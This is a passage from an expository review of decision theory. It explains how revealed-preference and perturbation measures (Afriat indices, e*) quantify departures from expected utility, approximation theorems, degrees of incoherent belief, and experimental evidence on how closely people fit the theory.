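Polisson and colleagues then measure the failure as Afriat does. They remove the most expensive part of each budget set, keep the bundle that the person chose, and find the largest remaining fraction at which some utility function for money fits. For (2, 5), any fraction above 0.75 leaves a bundle in the budget set that pays slightly more than (5, 2) on both heads and tails. At 0.75, one utility function that fits is a smoothly curving *u* for which an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who has £5 as to someone who has £2. With this *u*, (5, 2) is the best bundle that 9 points can buy, and (2, 5) is exactly as good. So the purchase scores 1 on the ordinary index and 0.75 on the expected-utility index.

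A score below 1 on the expected-utility index doesn't show which axiom the person violated. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates three scores. The first allows any increasing utility function. The second requires the function to respect stochastic dominance, meaning that it ranks one option above another if the former gives at least as good a chance of reaching every payoff level and a better chance of reaching some. The third requires expected utility. Each requirement is stricter than the one before, so the scores can only fall or stay level. The buyer's first purchase scores 1, 0.75 and 0.75. Her whole shortfall comes from violating dominance rather than independence, since (6, 3) dominates (2, 5).

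### Distorting beliefs, prices or utilities

Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, think that shrinking budgets is the wrong way to measure departures from expected utility. Moving a budget line inwards reduces how much the person can spend, but expected-utility theory connects choices to relative prices, which stay the same.

The connection is a condition familiar from introductory economics. Someone who is spending her points as well as possible must get the same extra expected utility from the last point she spends on each kind of ticket. Otherwise she could gain by moving a point from one kind to the other. Write *u′(x)* for the extra utility of one more pound when she already has *x* pounds. If she buys some of both tickets, then at her best bundle

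(probability of heads × *u′(h)*) / (probability of tails × *u′(t)*) = price of heads / price of tails.

This is called the first-order condition. Echenique and colleagues assume that people are risk-averse or risk-neutral, so *u′* never rises as people get richer. If the coin is fair, such a person should never buy more of the expensive ticket than of the cheaper one.

The purchase of (2, 5) doesn't satisfy the condition. An extra pound is worth at least as much to someone with £2 as to someone with £5, so the left-hand side is at least 1, but the right-hand side is ½. The condition can be met if we suppose that the buyer believed tails was twice as likely as heads and cared only about her average winnings. Both tickets would then look equally good value to her, and (2, 5) would be as good as any other way of spending 12 points.

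The perturbation measure, *e\**, is the smallest distortion that makes all the person's choices fit expected utility. A distortion of size *e* can multiply or divide the odds of one state against another by up to 1 + *e*, and it can differ from one choice to the next. Someone whose choices fit exactly has an *e\** of 0. The buyer needs a factor of 2, so her *e\** is 1. It stays at 1 when we add her second purchase, because we can pretend that she believed heads was twice as likely when she made it.

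We could instead pretend that she misread the prices and thought both tickets cost the same, or that a pound was worth twice as much to her if the coin landed tails. Each repair changes the first-order condition by a factor of 2. Echenique and colleagues prove in general that if a distortion of a given size in beliefs, prices or utilities makes a set of choices fit expected utility, then so does a distortion of the same size in either of the other two. So choices alone can't show whether someone misjudged the odds, misread the prices or had fluctuating tastes.

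### Why the measures disagree

The efficiency indices measure how many points the buyer lost through a mistake, while *e\** measures how far the buyer must have misjudged the odds or prices to make it. A large misjudgement can lose fewer points than a small one.

Suppose someone faces the original prices of 1 and 2 and buys (4, 4.1). She loses very little by buying slightly more of the more expensive ticket, since the mirror bundle costs 12.1 points instead of 12.2, and her expected-utility index is 0.992. But her *e\** is 1, as bad as if she had bought (2, 5), because she still bought more of a ticket that cost twice as much. Now suppose the prices are 1 and 1.25, and someone buys ten of the more expensive tickets and none of the cheaper ones. She paid 12.5 points for a lottery she could have had for 10, so her index is 0.80. But her *e\** is only 0.25, because misjudging the odds by a factor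 of 1.25 would explain her choice. The first person is therefore closer to expected utility when measured by the index, but further from it when measured by *e\**.

Aversion to risk also matters, because *e\** assumes it and the expected-utility index does not. Polisson and colleagues describe a pattern of three purchases that no expected-utility maximiser would make. Here it is with numbers:

- At prices of 1 and 2, a man buys (4, 4) when he could have had (6, 3) for the same 12 points.
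- At prices of 2 and 1, he buys (6, 6) when he could have had (4, 10) for the same 18 points.
- At prices of 5 and 2, he buys (3, 10) for 35 points when (4, 6) would have cost 32.

These purchases satisfy GARP and respect dominance. But if he maximises expected utility, the first purchase implies that 2*u(4)* ≥ *u(6)* + *u(3)*, and the second implies that 2*u(6)* ≥ *u(4)* + *u(10)*. Adding these inequalities gives *u(4)* + *u(6)* ≥ *u(3)* + *u(10)*, which the third purchase contradicts.

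His expected-utility index is nevertheless 1. Two of the three comparisons involve bundles that cost exactly what he spent, so disregarding even a tiny part of each budget removes them. His choices then fit a utility function that rises steeply just below £3, £4, £6 and £10 and is nearly flat in between. This function doesn't describe a risk-averse person, and *e\** allows only functions that do. For a risk-averse person, the first purchase requires the value of an extra pound to halve at £4, and the second requires it to halve again at £6, so it must fall by a factor of at least 4 between £3 and £10. The third purchase implies a factor of only 2.5. The two factors differ by a factor of 1.6. If the three choices are distorted equally to make up this difference, each distortion must be the cube root of 1.6, or about 1.17, so *e\** is about 0.17.

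| Purchases (heads, tails) | Ordinary index (CCEI) | Expected-utility index | Choices to discard for GARP | *e\** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) at prices 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 of 1 | 1 |
| The same, plus (5, 2) at prices 2 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 of 2 | 1 |
| (4, 4.1) at prices 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.992 | 0 of 1 | 1 |
| (0, 10) at prices 1 and 1.25 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 of 1 | 0.25 |
| (4, 4), (6, 6) and (3, 10), at the prices above | 1 | 1 | 0 of 3 | 0.17 |

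Echenique and colleagues found similar disagreements between the measures in real people's choices. One participant stayed close to equal payoffs and scored 1 on both indices but had a large *e\**. Two others had a small *e\** and a low expected-utility index. The researchers could explain the small *e\**, because these two generally bought less of whatever became more expensive, but they could not fully explain the low index.

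*e\** also depends on the prices on offer. When the states are equally likely, a person who cares only about average winnings and thinks the odds match the prices is indifferent between all the ways of spending her budget. A distortion large enough to make the odds match the prices can therefore account for any purchase. At prices of 1 and 2, nobody's *e\** can exceed 1, however badly they choose, so comparing values of *e\** from experiments with different prices is risky.

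### Pass marks and random choosers

Many studies count people as consistent if their efficiency index is above 0.95. Echenique traces this threshold to Varian, who admitted that it had no real basis. Varian suggested it for "sentimental reasons", because statisticians are used to working with 95% confidence. The index describes a share of a budget, so it is unrelated to a confidence level, which describes how often a statistical procedure is right. Other studies use 0.9, which is also arbitrary.

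There is no natural pass mark for *e\** either. Echenique and colleagues derive one by assuming that people misread prices, but only by amounts small enough that the misread prices could plausibly be mistaken for the real ones. The result depends heavily on what counts as plausible. In data from a Dutch survey panel, the share of people who failed ranged from 5% to 30% as the authors varied the assumed error rates while keeping their sum fixed.

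A high score is also weak evidence if almost anyone would get one. Economists therefore measure a test's power, which is how often someone choosing at random would fail it. The usual method, from the economist Stephen Bronars, is to simulate people who pick a random point on each budget line.

In the coin example, a person who spends all 12 points at prices of 1 and 2 can buy anything from 12 heads tickets to 6 tails tickets. She violates dominance if she buys more than 4 tails tickets, which happens one time in three if she chooses at random. She can't violate GARP with only one purchase. If she also chooses at random with the prices swapped, she violates GARP only if she buys more of the dearer ticket both times, which has a probability of one in nine. She fails the expected-utility test if she does so at least once, which has a probability of five in nine.

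A lower pass mark makes the test weaker still. With these two budgets, about 11% of random choosers fall short of a perfect efficiency index, 9% score below 0.95, and fewer than 3% score below 0.75. Passing at 0.75 is therefore almost no evidence of consistency. With fifty varied budgets, a random chooser has a negligible chance of reaching even 0.9, so reaching that score is much better evidence.

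The number of goods matters as well as the number of budgets. With two kinds of ticket, every violation of GARP includes two purchases that directly contradict each other. Dembo and colleagues used three equally likely states, where a person's choices can form a longer cycle in which no two purchases directly contradict each other. Using three states also gave them a stronger test of expected utility against its rivals, because some rival theories make identical predictions when there are only two equally likely states.

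Random choice is a convenient benchmark, though inconsistent people rarely choose at random. Echenique imagines a shopper with two personalities. One spends 98% of the budget on the second of three goods, and the other 98% on the third. The third good is cheap when the first personality shops. If the second good is cheap when the other shops, the shopper's efficiency index is about 0.2. If the first good is cheap instead, the index is 1. The shopper's tastes are equally unstable in both cases, and simulated random choosers score the same on both pairs of budgets.

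## If the axioms almost hold, is there an expected-utility function close by?

Yes, there is one as long as the person's preferences still form an ordering. Someone may rank all lotteries without contradiction and depart from expected utility only in how she values mixtures of them. Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, prove that if these departures are always small, some expected-utility function stays close to a function that represents her preferences, and they work out how close.

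### The relaxed axiom

The traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She would find any lottery over the three holidays exactly as good as some chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. That chance of Cardiff is the lottery's equivalent chance. It is 1 for Cardiff itself, 0.75 for Bangkok and 0 for Amsterdam.

Suppose a coin toss decides between Bangkok and Amsterdam. For an expected-utility maximiser, the equivalent chance of this gamble is the average of 0.75 and 0, which is 0.375. If the traveller finds the gamble only as good as a 36% chance of Cardiff, she departs from the theory by 0.015.

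The relaxed axiom allows any departure smaller than a fixed number ε. Suppose two lotteries have equivalent chances *α₀* and *α₁*, and the traveller gets the first with probability *λ* and the second otherwise. The equivalent chance *α* of this mixture must satisfy

|*α* − (*λα₀* + (1 − *λ*)*α₁*)| < ε.

Chambers and Echenique call this ε-reduction of compound lotteries. An experimenter can measure a departure by offering the traveller a list of chances of Cardiff and noting the chance at which she starts to prefer it to the gamble. But the axiom covers every mixture and an experiment can test only some of them, so it can only show that ε is at least a certain size.

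The theorem's other conditions must hold exactly. Preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, the best and worst lotteries must each give a single prize for certain, and a higher chance of the best prize must always be better. The theorem therefore doesn't cover someone who pays for a series of trades that leaves her with what she started with, however little she pays.

### How close is close?

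If there are *d* + 1 prizes and the relaxed axiom holds, we can choose a function *u* that represents the traveller's actual preferences and an expected-utility function *ℓ* so that the two differ by less than *d*ε on every lottery. On a lottery with only *k* possible prizes, they differ by less than (*k* − 1)ε.

In the proof, *u* is the lottery's equivalent chance, and *ℓ* is its expected utility when each certain prize's equivalent chance is used as that prize's utility. For a lottery with a 50% chance of Cardiff, 30% of Bangkok and 20% of Amsterdam, *ℓ* is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.725. To compare this with *u*, we can run the lottery in two stages. The first determines whether she goes to Cardiff, and the second determines which of the other two she gets if she doesn't. Each stage mixes two lotteries, so it adds an error of less than ε. A lottery with *k* prizes needs *k* − 1 stages.

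If ε is 0.02, the gap with three prizes is below 0.04, so the traveller's own value for this lottery is between 0.685 and 0.765. With eleven prizes, the theorem guarantees only a gap below 0.2, a fifth of the distance from the worst prize to the best.

Running the lottery in a different order gives tighter limits on the gap. If each round divides the remaining prizes roughly in half, eleven prizes need only four rounds, and the gap is below 0.08. With three prizes, we can separate Bangkok first. The remaining mixture of Cardiff and Amsterdam has no error, because its equivalent chance is its chance of Cardiff. The gap is then below 0.02.

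These numbers are meaningful only if the scale of the two functions is fixed. Dividing both functions by 100 would make the gap between them a hundred times smaller without changing any preferences. Chambers and Echenique therefore require both functions to run from 0 to 1 and to agree on every certain prize. Once we choose *u*, only one *ℓ* meets these conditions.

Whether a gap is small in practice depends on the best and worst prizes. Suppose the prizes run from nothing to £50,000, and utility rises in proportion to money from 0 to 1. The utilities of £3,000 and £4,000 then differ by only 0.02, so a gap of up to 0.04 could easily change a choice between gambles on these sums.

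The theorem also has a converse. If *u* and *ℓ* meet the same conditions and always differ by less than some number *δ*, the preferences satisfy the relaxed axiom with ε equal to 4*δ*. So preferences that are close to an expected-utility function in this sense can't violate the axiom by much. The limits are loose, though. With three prizes and an ε of 0.02, the theorem gives a gap of 0.04, and applying the converse to that gap gives an ε of 0.16.

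Chambers and Echenique prove a weaker result for the independence axiom itself. The axiom requires a person who is indifferent between two lotteries to stay indifferent when each is mixed in the same proportions with the same third lottery. The relaxed version allows her to lose that indifference if changing one mixture's proportions by less than ε would restore it. The gap is then below (*d* + 1)²ε, where *d* + 1 is the number of prizes. With an ε of 0.02, this bound is 0.18 for three prizes. For eleven prizes it is 2.42, which is useless because the scale only runs from 0 to 1.

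### The cost of using the nearby function

Suppose the traveller lets an adviser choose for her using *ℓ*, and *u* and *ℓ* never differ by more than *δ*. Of the lotteries on offer she would have chosen *p*, but the adviser chooses *q*. Then:

- *u(p)* ≤ *ℓ(p)* + *δ*, because the functions are close.
- *ℓ(p)* ≤ *ℓ(q)*, because the adviser chose *q*.
- *ℓ(q)* ≤ *u(q)* + *δ*, because the functions are close.

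Together these give *u(p)* ≤ *u(q)* + 2*δ*, so she loses at most twice the gap by relying on the adviser. With three holidays and a gap of 0.04, that is no worse than an eight-percentage-point drop in her chance of Cardiff.

The argument also works with the two functions swapped. If the traveller chooses for herself, she gives up at most 2*δ* as measured by *ℓ*, so she nearly maximises *ℓ*. Almost obeying the axioms therefore guarantees that her payoff loss is small, but not that she chooses as an ideal maximiser would. If the options are always nearly as good as each other, she and the adviser could disagree every time.

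### Repairing Allais's choices

Chambers and Echenique illustrate their idea with the usual answers to Allais's two choices, which they model with a version of prospect theory, a rival to expected utility in which people give distorted weights to probabilities. With the weights that Wu and González estimated in 1996, an 80% chance counts as about 70%, and a 25% chance as about 29%. Someone with these weights would prefer 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. This reversal disappears if the chance of 3,000 in the second choice rises from 25% to 27%, because the person then prefers the 3,000 both times.

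This makes the violation look smaller than it is. The function barely prefers the 4,000 in the second choice. If 3,000 for certain is worth 1, the 4,000 option is worth 0.293 and the 3,000 option 0.291, so a very small change would be enough to reverse the preference. Satisfying the relaxed axiom requires more than removing this one reversal. On this function, 3,000 for certain is as good as a 94% chance of 4,000. Under independence, a 25% chance of 3,000 would then be as good as a 23.4% chance of 4,000, but the function makes it only as good as a 19.8% chance. So ε has to be nearly 0.04 for this mixture alone.

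Chambers and Echenique also compare the prospect-theory function with expected utility on lotteries that give either the best prize or the worst. The expected utility of such a lottery is the probability of winning the best prize, and the prospect-theory value stays within about 0.1 of it. Their proof uses a different gap. If we measure *u* by equivalent chances, the two values are equal for these lotteries and differ only for lotteries that include prizes in between.

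### Unknown probabilities and delayed rewards

When people don't know the probabilities, some judge each option by the lowest expected utility it could have, and choose the option for which this is highest. Economists call these preferences maxmin expected utility. Suppose a man thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is somewhere between 40% and 60%, and that each pound is worth the same to him. A ticket that pays £10 if it rains is worth £4 to him, because he uses the lowest chance of rain. A ticket that pays £10 if it stays dry is also worth £4 to him, because he then uses the highest. Yet he values the two tickets together at £10, because together they pay that for certain.

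No single probability of rain fits both valuations. The best compromise is 50%, which makes each ticket worth £5, £1 more than he values it at. For tickets that pay £1,000, the difference is £100. Chambers and Echenique show that there is a nearby expected-utility function if violations of independence grow slowly enough as the stakes rise. His violations grow in proportion to the stakes, so no expected-utility function stays within a fixed distance of his preferences. If he could never win more than £10, the difference would never exceed £1, but it could still be a tenth of the prize.

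Other people may dislike unknown odds less as the stakes rise. Chambers and Echenique describe an example of such preferences that stays within one unit of expected utility, whatever the stakes.

Similar results hold for rewards at different dates. In the standard model, each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Suppose a woman follows this model with a tiny daily reduction, but also takes 5% off anything she can't have today. She prefers £100 today to £103 tomorrow, but £103 in 31 days to £100 in 30. Her valuations still stay within about 5% of the standard model at every date.

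### Beliefs that almost obey the laws of probability

People's beliefs can also be incoherent. A woman might think there is a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain. She should then be willing to pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and 60p for one that pays £1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she pays £1.20 and gets back £1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

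Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, measure how incoherent a person is by dividing this loss by the size of the bets. They divide because the loss grows with the number of tickets even when her beliefs stay the same. A gambler who sold her ten of each ticket would win £2 instead of 20p. Her degree of incoherence is 0.1 if the size of the bets is the total of the two £1 stakes, and 0.2 if it is the larger stake.

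An earlier paper, *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1999), instead divides the loss by the amount one side risks. The woman risks £1.20, which gives 1/6, and the gambler risks 80p, which gives 1/4.

These choices affect who counts as more incoherent. Suppose exactly one of three horses will win a race. One person gives each horse a 50% chance, and another gives them 60%, 70% and 20%. Measured against the total stakes, both score about 0.17. Measured against what the gambler risks, the first scores 1/3 and the second 3/7, because the gambler can do better against the second by leaving out bets on the third horse.

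Schervish and colleagues point out that Bayes' rule can still be useful to an incoherent person. Suppose someone gives the three horses in a race probabilities of 20%, 30% and 40%, which add up to 90%, and has to say how likely the second horse is to win if the first loses. Bayes' rule gives 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4), or about 43%. By the 1999 paper's formula, any answer between 37.5% and 50% leaves unchanged the rate of profit that a gambler can guarantee by betting against them. The Bayesian answer always falls within this kind of range when the probabilities add up to less than 100%.

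But someone with incoherent beliefs may have several ways to do the calculation. This punter could also reason that the first horse has an 80% chance of losing, and divide 0.3 by 0.8 to get 37.5%. In *Updating Incoherent Credences*, De Bona and Staffel (2021) point out that the standard updating rule is undefined for incoherent beliefs, and they extend one of the betting arguments for the rule to cover them. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) propose using degrees of incoherence to guide people who are uncertain about logic or mathematics, such as someone who hasn't yet worked out the factors of 82,717.

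### When is it better to be less incoherent?

Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2018) that less irrational beliefs are generally more accurate and better at guiding action. *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* (Konek) illustrates Staffel's argument with Joshua, who gives a coin a 20% chance of landing heads and a 20% chance of landing tails. Joshua would sell two tickets for 20p each, one that pays £1 if the coin lands heads and one that pays £1 if it lands tails. He would collect 40p and pay out £1, so he is certain to lose 60p, or 0.3 of the total stakes.

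If he gradually raises both probabilities to 50%, his guaranteed loss falls to 0.2 of the stakes at 30% and to zero at 50%. His beliefs also become more accurate, however the coin lands. One measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, adds up the squared distances between his probabilities and the truth, which counts as 1 for the side that lands up and 0 for the other. His score falls from 0.68 to 0.58 at 30% and to 0.50 at 50%.

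Staffel claims that an incoherent person always has some route towards coherence that brings both benefits. She doesn't claim that every route does, or offer general advice about which one to take.

Konek objects that a smaller guaranteed betting loss need not lead to better decisions. Suppose Joshua knows that a coin lands heads 20% of the time. He can choose a safe bet that pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, or a risky one that loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. The safe bet is worth 3.8 on average and the risky one 4.6. If he relies on his 20% for heads, he rightly takes the risky bet. If he raises both probabilities to 50%, his beliefs are coherent, but he takes the safe bet and gives up 0.8 on average. He should have left heads at 20% and raised tails to 80%.

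Konek would keep Staffel's strategy but replace guaranteed betting losses with a measure of how well beliefs guide choices. He shows that if this measure is similar enough to the measure of accuracy, some way of making beliefs more coherent is guaranteed to improve them on both measures.

### Beliefs and values without closeness

In *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, Elliott (2017) asks how much of a person's behaviour has to make sense before we can work out her beliefs and values. He doesn't try to show that people are close to the ideal. His axioms cover only outcomes and simple gambles, which bring one outcome if some statement is true and another if it is false. They therefore allow her to choose badly in more complicated decisions.

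His method comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey and has three steps:

1. Find a statement she considers as likely as not. If she prefers wine to water, but doesn't care whether heads brings the wine and tails the water or the other way round, she gives heads a probability of one half.
2. Use even-chance gambles to measure her values. If she likes tea exactly as much as a coin toss between wine and water, tea's utility is halfway between theirs.
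3. Use those values to measure her other beliefs. If a gamble that brings wine if it rains and water otherwise is three-quarters of the way from water to wine, she gives rain a probability of 0.75.

These probabilities need not be coherent. She might give rain a probability of 0.75 and "rain or snow" a probability of 0.25, which an ideal Bayesian could not do. She would then pay 75p for a £1 ticket on rain and sell a £1 ticket on "rain or snow" for 25p, losing at least 50p whatever happened. The theorem does require the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to 1, and it requires her to treat two statements alike if she believes they are equivalent.

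One of Elliott's axioms is still very demanding, because it requires the agent's probability for rain to be the same whichever prizes she is gambling for. If we drop this axiom, the theorem gives a range of probabilities instead of a single number. For example, if she values one gamble on rain halfway between its prizes and another a quarter of the way up from its worse prize, the range is from 0.25 to 0.5. Elliott thinks the agent's real degree of belief probably lies in this range, provided she roughly maximises expected utility in simple gambles.

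Elliott has to specify in advance, rather than derive from preferences, which statements the agent has beliefs about. He also leaves it to experiments to establish whether ordinary people satisfy his axioms, though he thinks they come close in simple cases. In his view, the evidence against expected utility doesn't show that people are "nothing like expected utility maximisers", since even prospect theory averages utilities using weights that resemble probabilities.

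Elliott notes that his simple gambles can't express Allais's original problem, which needs gambles with three outcomes. Kahneman and Tversky's version needs only two, and Elliott's theorem can accommodate the usual answers. Most people prefer 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Suppose a woman's utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for 3,000 and 1.2 for 4,000, and she believes the 80% gamble has a 0.7 probability of winning and the 20% and 25% gambles 0.3 each. Her expected utilities are then 1 against 0.84 in the first choice and 0.36 against 0.30 in the second, so she gives the usual answers. She maximises expected utility in both choices, but only because her beliefs differ from the odds the experimenter gave her.

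## How close do people come in experiments?

In experiments, expected utility closely fits the choices of roughly a sixth to two-fifths of people, depending on the task, the threshold for a close fit and how much practice people have had. Most of the others are far from choosing at random, but they depart from the theory in different ways on different tasks.

### Fifty choices between three tickets

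In a 2026 study in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Dembo and colleagues tested 168 undergraduates at Berkeley and UCLA. Each student made 50 choices like the ticket buyer's, but with three equally likely states instead of two. A computer screen showed the combinations of payoffs she could afford as a flat surface in three dimensions, and she clicked on the one she wanted. The prices changed at random between choices. At the end, the computer picked one of the 50 choices at random and paid her for it, so every choice could matter.

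| Requirement | Perfect score | Score above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| The choices fit some utility function | 16.1% | 63.1% |
| The function also respects stochastic dominance | 0% | 28.0% |
| The function has the expected-utility form | 0% | 16.1% |

A few students followed easily recognised patterns that came close to maximising expected utility. One bought nearly equal numbers of all three tickets whatever they cost, as an extremely cautious person would. Another spent nearly everything on the cheapest ticket, which maximises average winnings. A third spent about the same amount on each ticket, which is the best policy for someone whose utility is the logarithm of money.

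A fourth student often bought equal numbers of two tickets with different prices. This doesn't fit expected utility, but it satisfies dominance. It could be explained by rank-dependent utility, a rival theory in which the weight on a payoff depends on how it ranks among the possible payoffs. Most students' patterns were much less clear than these.

The table implies that 121 of the 168 students failed the dominance requirement at 0.95, and that only 20 more passed it but failed expected utility. Students averaged 0.875 for dominance and 0.852 for expected utility, so most of their shortfall from expected utility was present before independence was required. For 85.1% of them, the shortfall on dominance was larger than the further drop from the dominance score to the expected-utility score.

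This is a problem for most of the theories that economists developed in response to Allais. They drop independence but keep ordering and dominance, so for these students they could raise the average score from 0.852 to 0.875 at best. Theories that allow preferences to form cycles don't explain the violations either. Every student who violated GARP made at least one pair of choices that directly contradicted each other, and Dembo and colleagues point out that such theories don't allow this.

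The index may miss some violations of independence because it depends on a person's worst purchase. Someone who gives up 15% of one budget by violating dominance can commit many smaller violations of independence without lowering her score any further. As a partial check, Dembo and colleagues simulated people who had the same dominance scores as the students but otherwise chose at random. The index could miss their violations in the same way, yet they had lower expected-utility scores than the students at every level of dominance score. Among those who scored above 0.95 for dominance, where the index can miss little, 65.5% of the students but only 4.2% of the simulated people departed less from independence than from dominance.

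Every state in the experiment had a probability of one third, so people also had little chance to behave as they do in Allais's choices, which depend on how people respond when a large probability becomes a small one. Dembo and colleagues cite a review of 81 experiments which concluded that Allais's pattern is fragile and appears mainly with small probabilities or large hypothetical prizes. They also examined 46 people from an older experiment in which the two states were not equally likely. In that group, violations of independence mattered about as much as violations of ordering and dominance.

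### The wider public

Echenique and colleagues analysed three online experiments with panels of Dutch and American adults. Each participant made 25 choices whose payoffs depended on which of two equally likely states occurred. Of the 3,724 participants, five made choices that fitted risk-averse expected utility exactly. Among the rest, the median *e\** was 2.7 in the Dutch panel and 2.5 and 2.1 in the American ones.

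These distortions are large. An *e\** of 2.5 means multiplying the odds by as much as 3.5, as if the person sometimes thought a fair coin had a 78% chance of landing heads. Yet Echenique and colleagues also tested whether each person could be an expected-utility maximiser who misreads prices, and they rejected this for at most 30% of the Dutch panel and 11% and 21% of the American panels.

Both results can be true because *e\** has to be large enough to cover a person's worst choice. Someone who misreads 50 prices by random amounts will misread a few badly, and those few will determine her *e\**. An expected-utility maximiser who misreads prices could therefore have a high *e\**, so the test rejects expected utility only when *e\** is higher than such misreading would plausibly produce.

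The test also allows for a lot of misreading of prices. Even in the strictest version, someone could tell the real prices from the misread ones better than by guessing, by comparing how much they varied. The other versions allow for more misreading and reject even fewer people.

So a person can pass this test without being close to expected utility. At least 70% of the Dutch panel passed, which means that their poor fit could be due to misreading. By contrast, the 16.1% of Californian students who scored above 0.95 had a good fit.

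Echenique and colleagues also report efficiency indices for one American panel, so it can be compared more directly with the students. The panel's median was 0.89 on the ordinary index and 0.73 on the expected-utility index, compared with 0.97 and 0.87 for the students. The panel members made half as many choices and faced only two states, and both differences make high scores easier to get. Dembo and colleagues simulated people who respected dominance but otherwise chose at random. These simulated people scored above 0.9 for expected utility just over 20% of the time with three states and more than 80% with two. The panel's lower scores therefore probably reflect the people or the setting, although the two groups also faced different prices.

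A single choice can have a large effect on *e\**. Everyone in that American panel faced the same 25 budgets, and 172 of them had exactly the same *e\**, 3.59. On one budget, one ticket cost about 4.6 times as much as the other, and buying even slightly more of the more expensive ticket was enough to produce this score. Echenique and colleagues recalculated *e\** without each person's worst one or two choices and found that its relation to the ordinary index and to people's characteristics stayed much the same.

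People with consistent preferences were not reliably close to maximising expected utility. Among those with a perfect ordinary index, *e\** varied as widely as in the whole sample. Most people with a low *e\** bought less of a ticket when its price rose.

### Practice without feedback

People may do worse on an unfamiliar task the first time than after some practice. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, had 308 people at laboratories in St Andrews and Bonn make the same 15 choices five times. Each choice offered two, three or four lotteries from a set of seven, and each lottery had three possible prizes of up to 24 pounds or euros. Participants could also put off a choice, at a cost of half a pound or euro if that choice was later drawn for payment. They did not learn the results of their choices until the end.

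| | First round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| Choices fit expected utility | 24% | 40% |
| Choices fit some stable ranking of the lotteries | 34% | 57.5% |
| Reversed a preference between two lotteries | 60% | 31.5% |
| Violated transitivity | 25% | 12% |
| Violated independence | 32% | 25% |
| Violated stochastic dominance | 7% | 3% |
| Median time per choice | 16.2 seconds | 6.3 seconds |

People improved most at avoiding reversals, such as picking lottery A over B from a pair but B over A from a set of three. Violations of independence fell by less, and that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.06). People were choosing more than twice as fast by the end, so the improvement didn't come from slower, more careful thought. It also didn't come from learning how the lotteries turned out.

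Dohmen and Gerasimou also looked at all 75 decisions together. If a person's choices varied between occasions, they allowed that she might be indifferent. On this basis, 53 participants (17%) fitted expected utility throughout, and all but one of them were averse to risk. Someone who always took the lottery whose prizes varied least would also have fitted expected utility on all 15 of these choices, so the experiment can't distinguish a person who had learned to weigh prizes and probabilities from one who had settled on a cautious rule.

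Participants in this experiment violated independence more often than dominance, the reverse of what happened with the Californian students. The difference is even clearer when the rates are compared with chance. Two of the pairs allowed a violation of dominance, so someone who tossed a coin for each would violate it at least once 75% of the time. In the last round, 3% of participants did. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the two pairs that tested independence would violate it half the time, and 25% of participants did.

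Dohmen and Gerasimou think that the way the choices were presented explains why their participants so rarely violated dominance. One of their pairs was:

- a 10% chance of nothing, 60% of £10 and 30% of £20
- a 20% chance of nothing, 50% of £10 and 30% of £20.

The first lottery is clearly better, because it replaces part of the chance of nothing with a chance of £10. To respect dominance on a budget surface, a person has to notice which ticket is most expensive each time the prices change, and avoid buying more of it than of the others.

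The test of independence was less transparent. In one pair of lotteries, the first gave a 25% chance of nothing, 30% of £10 and 45% of £20, and the second gave a 25% chance of nothing, 40% of £9 and 35% of £24. The other pair halved all the chances of winning, which produced probabilities such as 17.5% and 22.5%. Both lotteries in each pair had the same average winnings, so people had no obvious reason to prefer either. Participants put off choosing between the lotteries in the second pair far more often than they put off any other choice. Some of the violations of independence may therefore reflect very weak preferences.

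### How much of people's choices can the theory predict?

A theory can fail an exact test and still predict most of what people do. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019), a theory's predictions are compared both with a simple baseline and with the best predictions anyone could make from the same information:

completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error).

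The second comparison matters because people can value the same lottery differently. If one person values a lottery at £10 and another values it at £20, any rule based only on the lottery has to be wrong about at least one of them. A theory shouldn't be judged worse for failing to predict such differences.

Fudenberg and colleagues used data from 179 students in Zurich, who had each valued 50 lotteries by stating the lowest certain payment they would prefer to the lottery. Every lottery had two outcomes, and half involved losses. To estimate the lowest achievable error, they predicted each valuation from the average of other valuations of the same lottery. They tested both expected utility, with a single utility function for everyone, and cumulative prospect theory, a later version of prospect theory.

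| Prediction | Average squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average winnings (the baseline) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Average of other valuations | 65.58 | 100% |

The 11% measures how much a curved utility function improves on a straight one. Someone who values every lottery at its average winnings already maximises expected utility, with a straight-line utility function, so the score doesn't mean that people are 11% of the way to being expected-utility maximisers. A cruder baseline, such as predicting the same valuation for every lottery, would give both theories higher scores.

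Fudenberg and colleagues also tested a narrow version of expected utility, in which utility is money raised to a power. The best-fitting power was 0.98, which makes the utility function almost a straight line. As written, their formula predicts that people will state a lottery's expected utility, when it should convert this back into money. With square-root utility, an even chance of £100 or nothing has an expected utility of 5 but is worth £25 to the person. This error makes it hard for any strongly curved function to fit the data. Their formula for prospect theory has the same problem, but its best-fitting curves for gains and losses were almost straight too, so nearly all of prospect theory's advantage must have come from distorting the probabilities.

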